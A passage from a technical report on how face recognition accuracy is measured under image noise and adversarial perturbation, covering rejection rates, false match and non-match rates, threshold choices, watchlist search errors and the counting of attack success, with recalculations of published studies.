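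The conclusion about fairness changed too. The study of academic detectors concluded that they showed less demographic bias than commercial ones. With the fourth dataset and the new measure, Dooley and colleagues found no systematic difference in bias between academic and commercial detectors.

### What a clean reference hides

Apart from the missing boxes, Dooley and colleagues had a good reason to use detections on clean images as the ground truth. They wanted to know how corruption changes a detector's output, and comparing against hand-drawn boxes would have mixed that change with mistakes the detector already makes on clean images.

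The drawback of using the detector's output on the clean photograph as the reference is that a face missed there never counts as a miss. If the detector misses the face again under noise, the two outputs agree and the tester records no error, but if it finds the face, the tester records an error even though the detector did better.

An invented example shows how far this can distort a comparison. Two detectors each receive 1,000 photographs with one face apiece:

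| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Faces found on clean images | 990 | 700 |
| Of these, still found under noise | 891 | 665 |
| Share kept under noise | 90% | 95% |
| Share of all 1,000 faces found under noise | 89.1% | 66.5% |

Detector B looks more robust because it keeps a larger share of what it found at first. Yet it misses about a third of all faces under noise, and detector A misses about a ninth. If no new faces turn up under noise, the relation is

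recall under noise = recall on clean images × share kept

so a tester needs the recall on clean images, measured against boxes drawn by people, to turn a robustness score into the number of people a system will overlook.

Comparisons between groups of people have the same weakness. If a detector misses many dark-skinned people even in clean photographs, those it finds are probably the easier cases, so the difference between groups measured under noise may be too small.

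### Three commercial services on noisy faces

Kang and colleagues' tests of commercial recognition services show how much rejections can change a result. They sent the image pairs of LFW-C to Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent. For each corruption they reported the share of samples rejected, the accuracy on the accepted samples, and an overall accuracy that counts every rejection as an error. The three figures are linked. If a service receives N pairs, accepts A of them and decides C correctly, then

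C/N = (A/N) × (C/A)

or, in words,

overall accuracy = (1 − rejection rate) × accepted accuracy

The results for Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severity levels, were:

| Service | Rejection rate | Accepted accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 89.96% | 99.17% | 9.95% |
| iFLYTEK | 71.75% | 91.65% | 25.89% |
| Tencent | 48.87% | 95.94% | 49.05% |

For Aliyun, the formula gives 0.1004 × 0.9917, or just under 10%. The service's accuracy under Gaussian noise can truthfully be reported as 99% or 10%, depending on whether missed or rejected faces count as errors.

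Each service was given 6,000 pairs at each of five levels, for a total of 30,000 comparisons. The percentages imply that Aliyun rejected about 26,990 and gave about 25 wrong answers, while Tencent rejected about 14,660 and gave about 620 wrong answers. Tencent's service is more useful to honest users, but it made roughly 25 times as many wrong decisions. Kang and colleagues don't divide those decisions into false matches and false non-matches, so it's unclear how many would have let a stranger in.

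The other random noises also caused many rejections. Aliyun rejected at least 81% of the samples under each of them, whereas no service rejected more than 0.6% under JPEG compression. Aliyun rejected every sample under salt-and-pepper noise, so its accepted accuracy there is undefined, but Kang and colleagues record it as 0% and include it in the average.

That single entry changes the ranking. The following recalculation is arithmetic from the published results and does not appear in the paper:

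| Service | Published average of accepted accuracy | Average without salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 94.47% | 99.20% |
| iFLYTEK | 93.29% | 93.43% |
| Tencent | 96.71% | 98.22% |

Tencent has the highest published average, and Kang and colleagues say it has the highest accepted accuracy. Leaving salt-and-pepper noise out of the average puts Aliyun ahead by about one point. Both averages include the result for clean images, which doesn't change the order. Dividing all correct answers under the 20 corruptions by all accepted samples also avoids the undefined entry, and gives 99.3% for Aliyun, 98.2% for Tencent and 93.8% for iFLYTEK.

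Each service was scored on the samples it had accepted, so Aliyun may lead because it accepted only the easiest ones rather than because it has the better recognizer. Comparing the services on the pairs that all three accepted would be fairer. Tencent remains well ahead on overall accuracy, which includes the rejections, averaging 78.61% against 69.72% for iFLYTEK and 64.27% for Aliyun.

It is also unclear how often the services failed on a single photograph. Kang and colleagues refer to rejected "images" in one place and "samples" in another. The formula holds only if the samples are pairs, because accuracy is measured on pairs. If both images in each pair were noisy, which seems likely because the testers corrupted the whole dataset, a rejection rate of 48.87% for pairs means that Tencent's service failed on between 24.4% and 48.9% of the images, or 28.5% if failures within a pair were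 independent. The rate for single images is the relevant one for a border gate, which compares one fresh photograph with a clean passport picture.

### Why the open models looked better

Under Gaussian noise, ArcFace, a free model, scored 93.21% and Tencent's commercial service 49.05%. Only the commercial services had to find the faces in the noisy images, so the gap doesn't show that ArcFace is far better at recognizing them. The services rejected none of the clean crops, so cropping alone didn't cause them to reject noisy ones.

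The scoring also differed. An open model always returns a score, so on a test with equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, it would get 50% by guessing, while a service that returns nothing gets 0%. When face recognition controls a door, however, rejecting a stranger is correct. If the tester counted every rejection as "no match" and genuine and impostor pairs were rejected equally often, Aliyun's 9.95% would become about 55%.

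Tencent's service scored 95.94% on the pairs it accepted, higher than ArcFace scored on all pairs, but the accepted pairs were probably easier. A fair comparison would require adding the noise to the original photographs, giving ArcFace its own detector and counting both systems' failures in the same way.

### From comparison errors to system errors

FNMR and FMR describe only the pairs that a system compares. The false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate describe the result of the whole attempt, which is what a person at a gate cares about. Biometric Update's *how are biometric systems evaluated* notes that people often use the two sets of names interchangeably. However, the rates differ whenever a system fails to acquire some faces.

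A genuine user is turned away if the system acquires no usable face, or if it acquires one and then fails to match it. An impostor gets in only if the system acquires a face and then matches it wrongly. For a single attempt at verification, this gives

false rejection rate = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

false acceptance rate = (1 − FTA) × FMR

Suppose noise makes a system fail to acquire half of all faces, while FNMR stays at 5% and FMR at 0.1%. Then

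false rejection rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5%

false acceptance rate = 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.05%

Without failures to acquire, the rates would be 5% and 0.1%. Noise has therefore halved the false acceptance rate. A vendor who reported only that figure could claim that noise makes the system more secure, but a system with a broken camera would have a false acceptance rate of zero.

The formulas assume that the system fails to acquire a face equally often for genuine users and impostors. This is doubtful if an impostor can choose how to present himself. An impostor who makes sure his face is well lit and centred may have an FTA near zero, and his chance of a false match is then the full 0.1%.

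If a system allowed three attempts and each failed independently, it would turn away a genuine user only 14.5% of the time, but an impostor's chance of being accepted would rise to about 0.15%. If a faulty sensor or a dark corridor causes the failures, however, the later attempts will probably fail too, and the false rejection rate will stay close to 52.5%.

The harm from a rejection depends on what happens next. If a phone or gate misses or rejects a face, it stays locked, so an intruder gains nothing and the harm falls on honest users. This protection depends on how secure the fallback is. If a rejected user can get in with a four-digit code or past a tired guard, an intruder may want the system to reject him.

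A watchlist camera raises an alarm only when it finds a match, so a missed face helps a wanted person just as a false non-match does. A rejection that would protect a door is therefore a security failure on a watchlist, even if both systems use the same software. With the figures above, and taking FNMR as the chance that the search misses a listed person whose face the camera has acquired, the system would overlook 52.5% of the wanted people who pass. Several cameras would reduce that share, but by much less if the same cap or bad lighting defeats all of them.

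### Rejecting images for poor quality

Some systems reject faces on purpose. After detection, they compute a quality score for each image and discard those below a threshold, aiming to remove the ones the recognizer would get wrong. How well this works depends on how well the score predicts recognition errors.

Biometric Update's *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (September 2026) describes one test in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares webcam pictures from airport arrivals with good application photographs. NIST sets the threshold so that a group of 15 accurate recognizers has an FNMR of 1%, then removes the 1% or 5% of images with the lowest quality scores and recalculates the FNMR.

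A perfect quality score would bring the FNMR to zero once NIST had removed the first 1% of images, whereas a score no better than chance would leave it at 1% however many images NIST removed. The scores tested are not perfect, because they don't always give low values to the images that cause non-matches. In a second test, which uses poorer pictures from kiosks, some of the images that cause errors remain even after NIST removes the 20% with the lowest scores.

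Even a perfect image-quality score reduces false rejections only if the users it turns away can take a better photograph. Removing the worst 1% of images lowers the false non-match rate (FNMR) from 1% to 0% but raises the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) from 0% to 1%, so the system turns away as many genuine users as before. A system that removes 20% of images turns away at least 20% of genuine users on the first attempt, even if it makes no errors on the rest.

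Field data suggest that most images rejected for low quality scores would have worked. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, evaluated OFIQ, an open-source quality tool developed under Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, on 32 million images. About 23.7% of the agency's active enrolment images scored below 25, a possible cut-off, but roughly 90% of those were still usable for recognition. UNHCR still saw some value in a cut-off because removing the lowest-scoring images brought a disproportionate improvement.

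The US Department of Homeland Security got less favorable results when it tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognizers. Many of them matched images that OFIQ had rated very low, and filtering by its overall score hardly reduced errors. Asking people for another photograph did not always improve the image enough to be worthwhile. OFIQ showed more promise for choosing the best of several pictures already taken.

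An unpublished European evaluation of visa data found that higher quality scores did go with fewer false non-matches. These results can all be right because, as Biometric Update points out, the images, populations and recognizers differed. A quality cut-off that works for visa photographs may therefore need to be tested again before it is used on noisy camera images, with the rejected faces counted in the result.

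## Error rates of recognition under noise

A system that has found a face and accepted the image can still misidentify the person. Engineers measure how often this happens in several ways, and the same noisy images can give an error rate of 11% by one measure and 65% by another. The definitions below assume that the system acquires every face, but some testers also count failures to acquire in their published error rates.

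### Errors at a threshold

The false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) both depend on the threshold, T:

FMR(T) = impostor pairs scoring T or more / all impostor pairs

FNMR(T) = genuine pairs scoring below T / all genuine pairs

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) uses the same notation. The false match rate (FMR) is how often the system takes a stranger for the person he claims to be. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is how often it rejects the right person. Either rate can be brought to zero by moving the threshold far enough, so a report that gives only one of them doesn't show how accurate the system is.

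The usual solution is to fix the FMR at a level the operator can tolerate and see how many genuine users still get through. This is the true accept rate (TAR) at a fixed FMR:

TAR = 1 − FNMR(T), with T chosen so that FMR(T) has the stated value

The true accept rate (TAR) is one minus the false non-match rate (FNMR) at the same threshold, but reporting TAR can make a large increase in errors look small. A fall in TAR from 99.9% to 99.8% doubles the share of genuine attempts that are rejected, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

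The equal error rate (EER) is the error at the threshold where the two rates meet:

EER = FMR(T) = FNMR(T)

The equal error rate (EER) summarizes how well a recognizer separates genuine from impostor pairs without requiring a choice of operating point. Few door-entry systems would use the EER threshold, because at an EER of 1% they would admit one stranger in a hundred.

Verification accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. If g is the share of genuine pairs in the test, then

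accuracy = 1 − [g × FNMR(T) + (1 − g) × FMR(T)]

On a balanced test, where half the pairs are genuine (g = 0.5), accuracy is 1 minus the average of the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate. It treats accepting a stranger and rejecting the owner as equally bad, which suits few real uses. Accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild also does not measure performance at strict operating points, because the test has only 3,000 impostor pairs, and an FMR of 0.01% would amount to 0.3 of a pair.

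### Frozen and reset thresholds

Noise changes the similarity scores of both genuine and impostor pairs. Genuine scores usually fall because noise hides features the two images share. Impostor scores may rise if both images are noisy, since the embeddings of badly degraded faces tend to cluster. A threshold set for clean images can then produce more false non-matches and more false matches.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the scores follow normal distributions with these values:

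| | Genuine pairs, mean | Genuine pairs, standard deviation | Impostor pairs, mean | Impostor pairs, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Noisy images | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

For a normal distribution, the error rates follow from the means μ and standard deviations σ:

FNMR(T) = Φ((T − μ_genuine) / σ_genuine)

FMR(T) = 1 − Φ((T − μ_impostor) / σ_impostor)

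where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The operator wants an FMR of 0.01% and sets T to 0.26 on clean images. That is 3.7 standard deviations above the impostor mean, which gives the desired FMR, and the FNMR is only 0.03%.

If the operator leaves the threshold at 0.26 under noise, the genuine mean is only 0.75 standard deviations above it, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) is Φ(−0.75), or 22.7%. The threshold is now two standard deviations above the impostor mean, so the false match rate (FMR) is 2.3%, more than 200 times the rate without noise.

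The operator could instead reset the threshold using noisy images. Returning the FMR to 0.01% requires a threshold of about 0.40, which is above the average genuine score. The system would then reject about 65% of genuine pairs. The table compares these settings with two that researchers often use, the threshold where the two error rates are equal and the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

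| Setting | Threshold | FNMR | FMR | Accuracy on balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.26 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.98% |
| Noisy, frozen threshold | 0.26 | 22.7% | 2.3% | 87.5% |
| Noisy, equal errors | 0.20 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| Noisy, highest accuracy | 0.215 | 13.1% | 7.5% | 89.7% |
| Noisy, FMR reset to 0.01% | 0.40 | 65% | 0.01% | 67% |

The last four rows use the same noise and the same recognizer. A vendor could truthfully report an accuracy of nearly 90%, but at that threshold one stranger in 13 would get in. The threshold that restores the original protection against strangers has by far the lowest accuracy.

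Error rates at a frozen threshold show how an installed system will perform when its images get worse. Error rates at a reset threshold show whether the recognizer can still tell people apart well enough to meet the same security requirement. A test report should give both and state which images the tester used to measure the FMR. Otherwise, "FNMR at an FMR of 0.01%" could mean either 23% or 65% in this example, and the label would be misleading for the 23% because the FMR on the noisy images was 2.3%.

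Resetting the threshold is harder in practice than in a laboratory because a camera receives a mixture of clean and noisy images. If one attempt in ten is noisy, for genuine users and strangers alike, the frozen threshold gives an overall FMR of 0.24%. To bring it back to 0.01%, the operator must raise the threshold to about 0.35. This rejects 49% of noisy genuine pairs and increases the rejection rate for clean genuine pairs from 0.03% to 0.6%.

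An operator would have fewer of these problems if noise did not change impostor scores. NIST accordingly considers an FMR that stays stable when the data change desirable in a recognition algorithm. With such an algorithm, a fixed threshold would still reject more genuine users under noise, but it would not accept more impostors.

### Mugshots and kiosks

NIST tests recognizers that developers submit and reports their false non-match rate (FNMR) at a stated false match rate (FMR). The table gives the lowest FNMR for each kind of image in NIST's October and November updates, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

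| Test | FMR | Lowest FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot against mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% |
| Visa photograph against border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% |
| Border photograph against border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% |
| Kiosk photograph against border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.72% |

The lowest FNMR on kiosk images is nearly 19 times the lowest on mugshots, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the kiosk test uses a tenfold lower FMR and a stricter threshold alone raises the FNMR. In the invented example, moving from one false match in 100,000 to one in a million would nearly triple the FNMR on clean images, from 0.13% to 0.38%. The effect on NIST's mugshots could be larger or smaller, depending on how their scores are distributed.

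The gap is even wider between the visa and kiosk tests, which have the same FMR, at a factor of about 27. Travellers at self-service kiosks may not look straight at the camera, and the light and angle vary. The gap therefore reflects pose and lighting at least as much as sensor noise, so a test that only adds random noise to good portraits would not reproduce it.

Conditions also affect these error rates more than the choice of product does, at least among good products. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (March 2026) gives an FNMR of 1.08%, about four times the leading rate, for a recognizer ranked 112th out of more than 350 on the border test. For the leaders, the FNMR is 13 times as high on kiosk photographs as on border photographs.

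### Comparing a loss with guessing

Many benchmarks summarize robustness as the share of clean accuracy that a recognizer loses. Kang and colleagues call this the relative corruption error (RCE):

RCE = (clean accuracy − accuracy under corruption) / clean accuracy

RCE reaches 100% only when accuracy falls to zero, but guessing gives 50% accuracy on balanced pairs. A recognizer that falls from 99.5% accuracy to guessing therefore has an RCE of just under 50%, even though it can no longer tell whether two faces match.

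A fairer measure divides the loss by the advantage over guessing that the recognizer had at the start:

chance-corrected loss = (clean accuracy − accuracy under corruption) / (clean accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

The chance-corrected figure is 0% if the corruption doesn't lower accuracy and 100% if it reduces the recognizer to guessing. The table applies both formulas to accuracies that Kang and colleagues published for their version of Labeled Faces in the Wild. The chance-corrected figures were calculated for this report.

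| Model and noise | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | RCE | Chance-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, Gaussian | 99.50% | 93.21% | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| FaceNet, Gaussian | 99.23% | 87.84% | 11.5% | 23.1% |
| SphereFace, Gaussian | 98.20% | 73.13% | 25.5% | 52.0% |
| ShuffleNet, salt-and-pepper | 99.43% | 59.54% | 40.1% | 80.7% |

By RCE, ShuffleNet seems to keep 60% of its performance under salt-and-pepper noise. It keeps less than a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

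On balanced pairs, twice the accuracy minus 1 equals TAR − FMR, the share of genuine pairs matched minus the share of impostor pairs matched. The chance-corrected loss is the proportional fall in this difference. A system that matches 60% of genuine pairs and 60% of impostor pairs scores 0, the same as random guessing.

For these 19 models, correcting for guessing roughly doubles every loss but hardly changes the ranking, because their clean accuracies are so similar. The ranking can change when clean accuracies differ. For example, if one recognizer falls from 99% to 78% and another, tested on harder photographs, falls from 80% to 65%, the first has the larger RCE (21% against 19%), but the second loses more of its advantage over guessing (50% against 43%).

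The correction for guessing works only where accuracy should not fall below the guessing rate. Kang and colleagues' overall accuracy for commercial services includes rejections, so it can drop well below 50%. Tencent's service fell from 99.75% to 9.30% under salt-and-pepper noise, which the correction would turn into a meaningless loss of 182%. In an identification test with 1,000 people in the gallery, guessing finds the right person only 0.1% of the time, so dividing by the clean rate without the correction causes almost no distortion.

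Accuracy depends on the decision threshold, even after correction for chance. For the commercial services, Kang and colleagues determined the optimal threshold for each dataset, which an operator could not do without knowing what noise to expect. In the invented example, going from clean images to the noisy setting with the highest accuracy gives an RCE of 10% and a chance-corrected loss of 21%. Someone buying a face recognition lock needs to know the drop in TAR at an FMR of 0.01%, which is 65%.

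### When any increase counts as success

A summary can also exaggerate the harm. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) tested seven recognizers on video frames with faint vertical lines caused by electromagnetic interference. They filmed existing pictures of 50 people on a laptop screen, once with interference and once without, and got 240 frames from each clip.

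The study reports the false non-match rate (FNMR) at false match rates (FMRs) of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, which is good practice because it shows whether a conclusion depends on the operating point. The thresholds were set on 1,225 impostor pairs made from the original pictures and then kept fixed, so the FMR among disturbed frames could differ from these values. The 0.1% threshold also depends on only about one pair.

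Beside FNMR, they gave a measure called physical attack success. It is the share of people whose FNMR was higher with interference than without:

physical attack success = people whose FNMR rose / all people tested

A rise from 7.0% to 7.1% counts the same as a rise from 0% to 100%. The table shows results for GhostFaceNet, a small network for phones and similar devices; VeriLook, a commercial product; and DINOv3, a general vision model not built for faces. VeriLook does not allow a false match rate (FMR) above 0.1%.

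| Recognizer | FMR setting | FNMR, clean | FNMR, interference | People whose FNMR rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNet | 0.1% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 58% |
| GhostFaceNet | 1% | 7.6% | 7.1% | 54% |
| GhostFaceNet | 5% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 54% |
| VeriLook | 0.1% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 0.1% | 0.66% | 100.0% | 96% |
| DINOv3 | 1% | 0.06% | 98.3% | 86% |
| DINOv3 | 5% | 0.03% | 73.2% | 40% |

At an FMR of 1%, GhostFaceNet made slightly fewer errors on average with interference, yet the attack "succeeded" against 54% of the people. These results can both be true if the FNMR rose a little for most people and fell by more for the others. They are also about what one would expect if the interference had no effect. Two clips of the same person rarely give exactly the same FNMR, so chance alone would make the second one higher about half the time. Fifty coin tosses give at least 54% heads about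 one time in three.

The measure works better for VeriLook because its clean FNMR was zero. With interference, VeriLook failed on every frame for 11 of the 50 people and on none for the rest, so 22% is both the share of people affected and the share of comparisons lost. This is much stronger evidence of harm than GhostFaceNet's 54%. Two larger networks trained with the ArcFace method had an FNMR of zero at all three settings, with and without interference.

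Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Raising the permitted FMR lowers the threshold, which cannot increase the FNMR on the same pairs, but GhostFaceNet's clean FNMR rises from 6.0% at the 0.1% setting to 7.6% at the 1% setting. Fitzsimmons and Czajka drew random samples of frames, which may explain the rise. If so, sampling alone changed the FNMR by more than the interference did at 1%. DINOv3's results at 5% are harder to explain. If recognition got worse for only 40% of people and almost nobody had errors to begin with, the average FNMR could not be much above 40%, but the reported average is 73.2%, so the two measures can't both describe the same comparisons.

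The choice of genuine pairs also limits what the FNMR means. Each pair consists of two frames from the same clip, so both have the interference or neither does. A phone compares a new image with one it stored earlier, usually under better conditions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the interference would lock out an owner whose stored image is clean.

A third measure counts how often a disturbed face was accepted as somebody else. For VGG-Face, an older recognizer, this happened to 96% of people at the 5% setting. But each person could match any of 49 others. At an FMR of 5%, and treating the comparisons as independent, an undisturbed picture would match at least one of them with probability

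1 − (1 − 0.05)^49 = 92%

so the interference may have contributed almost nothing to the 96%. At the 1% setting the same calculation gives 39%, against reported values of 30% for VGG-Face and 54% for GhostFaceNet. Running the same count on the clean clips would have shown how much of this was due to interference.

### Errors in a search

The 92% shows how quickly false matches accumulate when a system compares one face with many. Identification therefore needs its own measures. The simplest is the rank-1 rate:

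rank-1 rate = searches that put the right person first / all searches for people in the gallery

The rank-1 identification rate measures how often the highest-scoring candidate is the right person. It counts only searches for people who are in the gallery, and it doesn't use a score threshold.

Two further rates fill these gaps. N is the number of people in the gallery, R the number of candidates that the operator looks at, and T the threshold:

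FNIR(N, R, T) = searches in which the right person is not among the first R candidates with a score of T or more / all searches for people in the gallery

FPIR(N, T) = searches that return any candidate with a score of T or more / all searches for people not in the gallery

The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is how often the system fails to identify a person enrolled in its database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often it returns a match for someone who is not enrolled. NIST (2021) calls a search with a threshold of T = 0 "investigation" and one with a higher threshold "identification". In an investigation, a detective looks through the candidates and may reject them all. NIST recommends measuring accuracy at a non-zero threshold for automated uses where false positives must be rare and people seldom intervene, such as aircraft boarding.

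If FMR is the same for every comparison and the comparisons are independent, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

In the invented example with a gallery of 1,000 people, the threshold of 0.26 gives an FPIR of about 10% on clean images, even though the FMR is only 0.01%. If noise is added and the threshold stays the same, practically every search for someone outside the gallery returns false candidates, 23 on average. The rank-1 rate falls from nearly 100% to about 47%. A 47% chance that the first candidate is right could greatly help a detective with a single blurred photograph, but a gate that opens for the first candidate above 0.26 would be worthless because it would admit almost every stranger.

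Error rates can also be lower for investigation than for identification on good images. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's page about its own results in NIST's tests, gives an FNIR of 0.13% at rank 1 in a gallery of 12 million mugshots, and 0.65% at a threshold that held the FPIR to 0.3%. In about one search in 200, the right person came first but scored below the threshold. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the search often put the right person first, but true and false matches were indistinguishable by score, so a human had to decide. NIST named poor image quality, ageing and facial injury as the main causes of the remaining errors.

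### When poor images raise false matches

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, provide evidence that whether a bad photograph makes a search more likely to identify the wrong person depends largely on how the operator sets the threshold.

Pangelinan and colleagues searched a gallery of police portraits of 12,926 Black men with photographs of 2,123 of them, once with those men's other portraits in the gallery and once without. The search photographs were clean, blurred, or reduced to 18×18 or 14×14 pixels and enlarged again. At 14×14, the eyes are about five pixels apart. The gallery images stayed clean. The experiment shows how thresholds behave when images lose detail, but it did not include random pixel noise, which might shift the scores differently.

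The recognizer was AdaFace, in ten versions that differed only in their random starting values. One method kept a threshold of 0.495, set on clean photographs. A second reset the threshold for each kind of image to balance the two errors, which requires knowing the right answers in advance. Pangelinan and colleagues' own method has no threshold and counts a photographed person as being in the gallery only if all ten versions rank the same gallery member first. The table gives the results for the smallest photographs and a gallery with two portraits of each man.

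| Method | People in the gallery whom it accepted | People not in the gallery whom it accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen threshold, 0.495 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Reset threshold, 0.322 | 64.4% | 34.9% | 64.8% |
| Agreement of all ten versions | 33.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% |

With the frozen threshold, the system missed nearly everyone in the gallery and accepted nobody outside it. On clean photographs, it had accepted 99.8% of the people in the gallery and 0.2% of the others, so degradation slightly reduced false positives. In the invented example, noise has the opposite effect because it raises impostor scores. Pangelinan and colleagues degraded only one image in each comparison. Cuellar and colleagues mostly found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with blurred search images and a clean gallery.

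Lowering the threshold to catch degraded faces brought back the false positives. Across all nine galleries tested, the system then accepted between 28% and 38% of people who were not in the gallery. It also matched some people who were in the gallery to the wrong person. For the smallest photographs, this happened in between 16% and 34% of the cases where it accepted someone in the gallery.

The last two methods in the table are within one point of each other in accuracy, although the reset threshold accepted about 22 times as many people who were not in the gallery. Choosing the threshold to maximize accuracy instead of to equalize the error rates would not have helped much. With one portrait per person, this choice raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.1% but reduced the share of gallery members accepted from 63.2% to 47.6%.

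For clean photographs and the same gallery, agreement among ten recognizers accepted 6.1% of people who were not in it, about 30 times as many as the frozen threshold. This weakens its appeal for police work, where a wrong name can lead to an arrest. The comparison is uneven, because Pangelinan and colleagues applied each threshold to one version at a time. A threshold on the average score of all ten would have been a closer comparison.

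Poor images can thus raise false matches in at least three situations. Both images may be poor, so that different people resemble each other. The operator may lower the threshold to recover missed faces. Or the system may have no threshold and always return its best candidate, so every search for a person outside the gallery produces a wrong name. Pangelinan and colleagues cite earlier studies with FPIRs above 20% when the search image, the gallery or both were poor, but they don't state the thresholds used. The figure therefore doesn't show how often such errors would occur at a fixed threshold.

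The results may also not hold for larger galleries. The largest gallery in the experiment had about 13,000 people, while NIST has tested with about 12 million. At that size, a photograph of someone not in the gallery would be compared with over 900 times as many faces, so even a slight rise in impostor scores could produce false matches that a test on 13,000 people would not show.

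## Success rates and budgets in adversarial tests

A noise test draws its disturbances from a fixed distribution, so two laboratories that follow the same protocol should get similar error rates. In an adversarial test, a program searches for a change that makes a particular system err. The error rate then depends on how large the change may be, how much information the program has about the system and how well it searches. In one experiment described below, a recognizer resisted 99% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it and none when the attacker knew everything.

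### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A dodging attack starts from a genuine pair and succeeds if it causes a false non-match. An impersonation attack starts from an impostor pair and succeeds if it causes a false match. Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, so a vendor can improve either result by moving the threshold, but the other gets worse. A fair test reports both at the same threshold.

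The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the recognizer's complete network and can compute how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the system's answers, and may compute the perturbation on a substitute recognizer in the hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

The perturbation budget limits the size of the change, δ, and its meaning depends on the norm that measures that size:

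- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value;
- the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes;
- the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed.

If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 112×112 colour crop by 8 grey levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 and an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. A black sticker on pale skin changes few values, but its ℓ∞ norm is close to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 excludes it. A system that withstands every change within that budget could therefore still fail against printed glasses.

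Once the tester has fixed the goal and the budget, the attack is an optimization problem. Let x be the photograph the attacker can change, r the reference image, s their similarity score and ε the budget:

dodging: make s(x + δ, r) as low as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

impersonation: make s(x + δ, r) as high as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Nobody can solve these problems exactly for a recognizer with tens of millions of parameters, so attack programs search for approximate solutions. A better search may succeed where a weaker one failed.

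The number of attempts also matters. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Attempts differ from queries, which are images the attacker sends to the system to work out a perturbation. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of queries among the usual measures of black-box attacks. An attacker may be able to send thousands of queries to their own phone unnoticed, but a dozen failed attempts at a guarded gate would probably draw attention.

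Finally, the tester has to state whether the attacker knew about the system's defences and adapted to them. Suppose a system compresses every image before recognition. An attack computed without the compression may fail only because compression damages the perturbation, so its failure is weak evidence that the system would withstand an attacker who takes the compression into account.

### Measuring success

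The attack success rate is the simplest measure:

attack success rate = wrong decisions the attacker wanted / attacks attempted

A success rate applies to a single perturbation budget. A tester can instead look for the smallest perturbation size ε that changes the decision on each pair, and report the median. Half of the pairs fail at or below that size.

The smallest perturbations also give the success rate at every budget:

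attack success rate at ε = share of pairs whose smallest successful perturbation is ε or less

Plotting this share against ε gives the success-budget curve, and the median is the budget at which the curve crosses 50%. The whole curve is useful because two recognizers' curves can cross. Suppose attacks succeed on 20% of recognizer A's pairs at a budget of 1 grey level and 95% at 4, compared with 40% and 60% for recognizer B. Then A is more robust at the smaller budget and B at the larger one. At a very large budget, nearly every attack on either recognizer may succeed, in which case the success rate no longer distinguishes them.

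An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so an attacker who has to submit a file can't change a pixel by half a level, although a program that feeds numbers directly into the recognizer can. A test that reports successes at budgets below one grey level should therefore also report whether the attacks still succeed after pixel values are rounded.

### Which attempts count

Researchers disagree on whether to count a recognizer's errors on clean images as successful attacks. Kilany and Mahfouz define an adversarial example as a changed version of an image that the system originally classified correctly, which excludes these errors. *RobFR* defines the attack success rate over all pairs in the test, including any that the system got wrong before the attack.

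If e is the error rate on clean pairs and A the error rate under attack over the same pairs, then the success rate among pairs that were correct at first is

(A − e) / (1 − e)

provided that the attack never turns a wrong decision into a right one. If A is 40%, this gives 39% for a recognizer with a clean error rate of 1%, but 29% for one with a clean error rate of 15%.

The difference matters most for recognizers trained to resist attacks, because that training often lowers their clean accuracy. One defended model in *RobFR* is 85.0% accurate on clean pairs. With equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, its attack success rate averages 15% over the two goals before any image is perturbed. The figure is below 2% for the ordinary models. A buyer needs the error rate under attack to know how often the system will fail, and the clean error rate to know how much of that failure the attack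 causes.

Faces the detector misses can change the result even more. Suppose the detector finds no face in 300 of 1,000 attempts, and the matcher makes the error the attacker wanted in 420 of the other 700.

| How the tester counts | Dodging a watchlist camera | Impersonation at a door |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faces dropped | 60% | 60% |
| Every attempt counted | 72% | 42% |

If a tester excludes images in which the detector finds no face, the reported success rate will be too low for dodging and too high for impersonation. A missed face helps an attacker who wants to avoid recognition, but not one who needs to be matched to someone else.

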